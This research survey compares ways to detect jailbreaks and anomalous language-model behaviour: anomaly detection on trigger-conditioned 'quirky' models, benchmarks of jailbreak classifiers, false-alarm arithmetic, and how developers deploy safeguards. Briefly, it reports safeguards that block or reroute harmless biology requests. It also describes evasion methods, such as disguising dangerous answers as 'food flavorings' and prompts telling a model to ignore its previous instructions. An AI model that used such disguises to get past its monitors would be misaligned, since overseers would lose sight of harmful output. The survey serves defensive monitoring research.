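Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models trained to answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models learned to answer correctly when the name came from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a rule of thumb that was only sometimes correct when it came from another, such as Bob. The researchers trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could recognise Bob-like behaviour on harder questions with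 names they hadn't seen.

The most relevant results are for questions where both methods give the same answer. On these, local outlier factor (LOF) applied to Mistral 7B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.81 on questions where the answers differed. Hidden states can therefore reveal a difference that the answer doesn't show. However, the prompts still contained different names, so the detector may have picked up which group a name belonged to rather than a different way of reaching the answer.

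The results also varied greatly between models and subjects. These are AUROC values averaged over the detectors:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Llama never properly learned the two behaviours for the hemisphere and science questions, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also flawed, since over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set. But Llama learned both behaviours for city populations and sentiment, and detection was still close to chance.

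*MAD research update 2*, from EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose work, traces the difference between the models to their hidden states. The centres of the Alice and Bob groups were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, and the distance between them explained detection performance well. Changing the detector would probably not have helped much. Johnston and colleagues found that the results of LOF and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, so both methods mostly succeeded and failed on the same ones.

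Access to unlabelled test data did help. A method that finds directions in which the test data varies more than the trusted data reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detectors without such access. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these techniques may be useful when the stakes are low, but aren't reliable enough for high-stakes uses.

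### Isolation Forest on raw hidden states

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes an earlier round of the quirky-model experiments that included Isolation Forest. The team fitted a forest of 20 trees to Mistral's hidden states at each layer, using only trusted examples. The first three columns of results give the AUROC averaged over layers, and the last gives the forest's AUROC at layer 13, where it did best overall.

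| Questions | Isolation Forest | LOF | Mahalanobis distance | Isolation Forest, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| Modular addition | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.997 |
| Multiplication | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.976 |
| City populations | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.971 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.739 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.523 |

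Isolation Forest scores below LOF in every row, as it usually did on text embeddings, but it does surprisingly well at layer 13, with an AUROC of 0.996. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. With the default depth limit, 20 trees can apply at most 160 cuts to a prompt, so they can test less than 4% of the coordinates. An AUROC this high is possible only if the two behaviours differ on a large share of the coordinates. This supports the argument that a low intrinsic dimension can protect Isolation Forest from dilution.

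EleutherAI identified layer 13 by comparing AUROC values, which requires labels. Someone without labels could combine the scores from all layers. For LOF, combining them raised the AUROC on addition from 0.86 to 0.999, but EleutherAI gives no result for combined Isolation Forest scores on hidden states.

Performance on the sentence-implication task in the last row depended heavily on which features the detectors used. None of the three detectors did much better than chance on the hidden states. The team then tried features that estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" or "no" would change if the output of each attention head were replaced by its average. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. With these features, Isolation Forest's AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.88.

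The improvement didn't extend to every task. Averaged over all datasets, Isolation Forest had an AUROC of 0.76 with the new features and LOF had 0.85. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the methods based on such effects consistently did better than simpler ones that use only the hidden states.

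## Deployed detectors, labels and false alarms

Most of the successful detectors so far used labels at some stage, for example to build features or choose a layer. Running a detector with labels and one without on the same vectors would directly measure what labels add, but no such comparison appears to exist between Isolation Forest and a detector that uses labels on jailbreak responses. The closest evidence comes from random forests trained on labelled prompts, one of which is a released product.

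### Chosen cuts and random cuts

At each step, a random forest tries several coordinates and keeps the cut that best separates the labelled classes, whereas Isolation Forest cuts at random.

Suppose again that only one of 768 coordinates separates harmful texts from safe ones. A random forest commonly considers about √768, or 27, random coordinates per cut, so each cut has a 3.5% chance of considering the useful one. Over a path of 20 cuts, the chance of considering it at least once is 51%, compared with 1% for the eight random cuts of an isolation tree.

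Labels also help when the signal is spread across many coordinates. If harmful responses differ by 0.3 standard deviations on every coordinate, a cut halfway between the two averages classifies only 56% of responses correctly. But labels show which side of each cut is the harmful one, so a detector can combine cuts by majority vote. With 100 such cuts on independent coordinates, the vote would be right about 88% of the time. Isolation Forest can't combine cuts this way, because it only counts how many cuts it takes to isolate a response.

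*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, by Erick Galinkin and Martin Sablotny of NVIDIA, tests this approach on prompts. They combined 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and kept a fifth for testing. Random forests beat neural networks and nearest-neighbour search with three of the four encoders. The best version used 768-dimensional embeddings and 100 trees with up to 20 splits per path.

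| Test set | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth of their own data | 21.9% | 0.9% | 0.83 |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 0.28 |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.96 |

The JailbreakHub result is suspiciously good. The detector missed five times as many jailbreaks on prompts from the sources it trained on, where a detector should do best, as it did on JailbreakHub.

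Overlap between training and test data is a likely explanation. Galinkin and Sablotny cite the same paper as the source of both JailbreakHub and their largest training set. The published error rates also fit 29 missed jailbreaks and 24 false alarms in a test set of 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts. The model card for the released detector, NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, lists a training set called Wildjailbreak with the same numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The card repeats the JailbreakHub scores without mentioning a possible overlap.

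The JailbreakHub error rates imply a total variation distance of at least about 0.95 between jailbreak and harmless prompts only if the detector had not already seen the test prompts. The held-out test gives a safer lower bound of about 0.77, so embeddings still separate many jailbreak prompts from harmless ones.

The released product, NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, is also a random forest. According to NVIDIA, it classifies the user's prompt, so its scores don't show how well the same method would work on responses.

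### A labelled forest on internal signals

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, gave a random forest a small set of features from the model's hidden states while it reads a prompt. For a model with 32 layers, there are 48 features:

- 32 numbers, one per layer, measure how strongly the last token's hidden state points in the model's "refusal direction". This direction is the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts.
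- 16 numbers are probabilities of harm from support vector machines trained on labelled hidden states.

The forest has only 50 trees, with at most six cuts per path. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with the defence. The forest's training data included other examples of the first two attacks but none of the last two.

| Attack | In training? | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
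|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | yes | 48 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| PAIR | yes | 51 → 6 | 14 → 9 | 36 → 10 |
| MalwareGen | no | 91 → 4 | 9 → 5 | 24 → 10 |
| PromptInject | no | 50 → 41 | 43 → 18 | 50 → 40 |

The defence generalised well to MalwareGen, which contains requests for malicious code, but poorly to PromptInject, which contains prompts telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. MalwareGen may be easier because its requests resemble the harmful requests in the training data.

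AlignTree didn't increase refusals on four collections of harmless questions. But those questions test everyday reasoning and school science, so the result is only weak evidence about whether it would increase refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Attacks the labels don't cover

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much detectors trained with labels depend on familiar data. Fomin took about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. For a small Qwen model, the same comparison showed a drop from 0.998 to 0.829.

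Detection on some datasets was much worse than the average. With the usual threshold, the Llama classifier caught 99% of the attacks in one unfamiliar dataset, InjecAgent, but only 43% in another, HarmBench. The classifier for the small Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

One possible reason for the drop is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy, using the same Llama hidden states. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole drop, because removing 14 of them from a related classifier barely changed its AUROC.

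This is a serious weakness of labels, but it doesn't follow that Isolation Forest would do better on new attacks. An AUROC of 0.83 is still well above the 0.68 that Isolation Forest averaged on text embeddings with clean training data, although the two figures come from different tasks. Isolation Forest also catches a new attack only if it looks unusual, and an attack that is new to a classifier may not.

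The evidence better supports using both kinds of detector. Adding Feng and colleagues' anomaly detectors to a labelled classifier raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 46% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues' Isolation Forest had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-2 without using any examples of jailbreaks. It needed labelled examples of openly harmful requests, but these may go out of date more slowly than examples of particular attacks.

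### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and flags 5% of harmless responses. Among 100,000 responses:

- 100 are jailbreaks, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.
- Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 are right, which is about 1.9%.

A reviewer would have to read about 54 flagged responses for every jailbreak found. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only 95 harmless responses, a false positive rate of 95/99,900, or about 0.095%, which is roughly one-fiftieth of 5%. As a rule of thumb, half the alarms are correct when the false positive rate equals the share of jailbreaks times the true positive rate.

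The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 is not extreme. When Piet and colleagues cleaned a sample of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they found 54 jailbreaks alongside 19,650 harmless prompts, or about 1 in 365. They looked for jailbreaks only among prompts that drew a toxic answer from another model, so they may have missed some. But a company's paying customers might attack its chatbot less often than the users of a free research service.

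The results below are from the same calculation applied to published detectors, all of which check prompts. Zhang and colleagues' figures are for one kind of attack.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Alarms that are right at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' Isolation Forest | 93% | 5% | 1.8% |
| The same, stricter threshold | 74% | 1% | 6.9% |
| The same, strictest threshold | 19% | 0.1% | 16% |
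| Galinkin and Sablotny's random forest, held-out data | 78% | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| PromptGuard 2, as measured by Fomin | 48.5% | 0.4% | 11% |

PromptGuard 2 is Meta's classifier, trained on labelled examples. Labels alone don't prevent false alarms, since none of these detectors comes close to being right in half of its alarms. With a stricter threshold, a larger share of the Isolation Forest's alarms are correct, but it misses four out of five jailbreaks. NegBLEURT Forest flagged 20% of safe answers in its Llama-2 test, and only 0.5% of its alarms would be correct.

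The same effect appears in a real test on ToxicChat. Galinkin and Sablotny's second random forest, which uses a different encoder, caught 70% of the jailbreaks and flagged 4.6% of the other prompts. The published rates are consistent with 91 jailbreaks among about 5,000 prompts, so the forest caught 64 and raised about 230 false alarms. Only 22% of its alarms were correct, even though jailbreaks were 18 times as common as in the 1-in-1,000 example.

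### What real traffic does to Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest's false alarms would fall mainly on rare kinds of harmless responses, such as poems, code in unusual programming languages and answers in Welsh. The calculation leaves this out by spreading false alarms randomly across all harmless responses.

A category's rarity strongly affects how easily the forest can isolate its responses. If 10% of responses contain code, a subsample of 256 has about 26 of them, enough that each is hard to isolate. If one response in 1,000 is in Welsh, 77% of subsamples contain none and most of the rest contain just one, which the forest can isolate quickly. Jailbreaks that make up 1 in 1,000 responses are equally rare. If a chatbot's traffic also included ten harmless categories as rare and distinctive as the jailbreaks, at most one alarm in eleven would be for a jailbreak, even if the forest never flagged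 an ordinary response.

There seem to be no published figures for Isolation Forest's false alarms on poems, code or uncommon languages, but other detectors do flag unusual text that is harmless. Feng and colleagues' distance-based detector made their system flag 98% of harmless Swahili conversations. Fomin's classifier, which was trained on labelled examples, flagged 17% of harmless emails from the company Enron when its training data included none of them, compared with 0.8% when it included some. Isolation Forest could be worse, since it flags text only for being unusual.

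Attacks may be too common for Isolation Forest to flag. Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 jailbreak prompts from 76 templates, an average of 39 per template. They used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate which templates people would use, so the counts aren't observed traffic. In the simulation, a few popular templates came to dominate the daily samples.

Such repetition can cause masking, and in one dimension the gap needed to detect a cluster grows roughly with the square of its size. Masking should be weaker for responses than for prompts, because people use the same template to ask for different things. Removing near-duplicates before fitting the forest would help, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

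Traffic also changes over time. Suppose a company fitted its forest in October and a new tax law passes in November. Many harmless answers about the law could then fall at the edge of the October data and get high scores. Refitting the forest every week would lower those scores, but it would also lower the scores for any attack that had become common by then.

A detector trained on labelled prompts can avoid this trade-off if attacks change slowly. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week on its own predictions, so prompts it recognised as attacks kept that label in the new training data. Isolation Forest trains without labels, so it can't carry them forward this way.

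### What AI developers deploy

There appears to be no published account of Isolation Forest running on a chatbot's live responses. Companies don't describe everything they use, so this is only weak evidence that none of them has tried it. Researchers use the algorithm on language models in other ways. For example, *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) uses it to find unusual tokens in a model's vocabulary.

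The closest published alternative is Piet and colleagues' "active monitoring", which looks at what an attack does instead of how unusual it is:

1. A moderation tool checks whether the chatbot's response is harmful. If not, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. The system inserts ten other harmful requests into the rest of the prompt and sends the results to a small model.
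4. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the weekly retrained classifier. But it found some new attacks that the classifier missed. It needs no labelled jailbreaks, although it relies on a third-party moderation tool. The researchers tested it on their own dataset, not on live traffic.

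The large developers describe trained classifiers instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents Anthropic's first version, which had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Both learned from synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the response classifier by having the model disguise its answers, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Such responses look very typical because their text is about something harmless. An Isolation Forest that is given only the response's embedding would have the same weakness.

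Anthropic's newer classifiers therefore read the response together with the conversation. In tests by hired attackers, the old system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts and the new approach had 2 in 226,000. This is only weak evidence of an improvement, since the old failure rate would have produced about four failures in the second test.

The final version first runs a linear classifier on the model's internal states, then sends suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The false positive rate was therefore at most about 0.05%, which is what it would be if every alarm were false. This figure applies only to detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

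False alarms remain a problem even for these systems. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a biology question, it switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these switches by about 85%, mainly to avoid false positives. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic still expected its classifiers to block some harmless requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar two-stage design. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about a risky subject, such as biology or computer security. If it is, a specially trained reasoning model decides whether the response is dangerous enough to block. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal states and can pause a response while a second check runs.

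Google's published work covers prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal states to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the classifiers now running in Gemini. Existing designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so the team developed designs that handled long prompts better. They left responses to future work.

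Labels are expensive, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* points out that changing the policy also requires retraining the classifier. OpenAI's alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a language model that reads a written policy and applies it directly. Developers who lack labels can therefore describe what they want to catch instead of looking for anomalies. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

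Isolation Forest might still seem useful as a low-compute first stage, where false alarms matter less. In the example with 100,000 responses, suppose a second detector reviewed the 5,090 alarms, caught 95% of the jailbreaks among them and flagged 1% of the harmless responses. It would raise about 140 alarms, and 64% of them would be for actual jailbreaks.

But the second stage can't catch jailbreaks that the first one misses. If a forest has an AUROC of 0.65, and the scores of harmful and harmless responses are normally distributed with the same spread, it catches only about 14% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5%, so about 86% would never reach the second stage. The forest would also save little money, because a linear classifier on internal states the model has already computed costs almost nothing to run.
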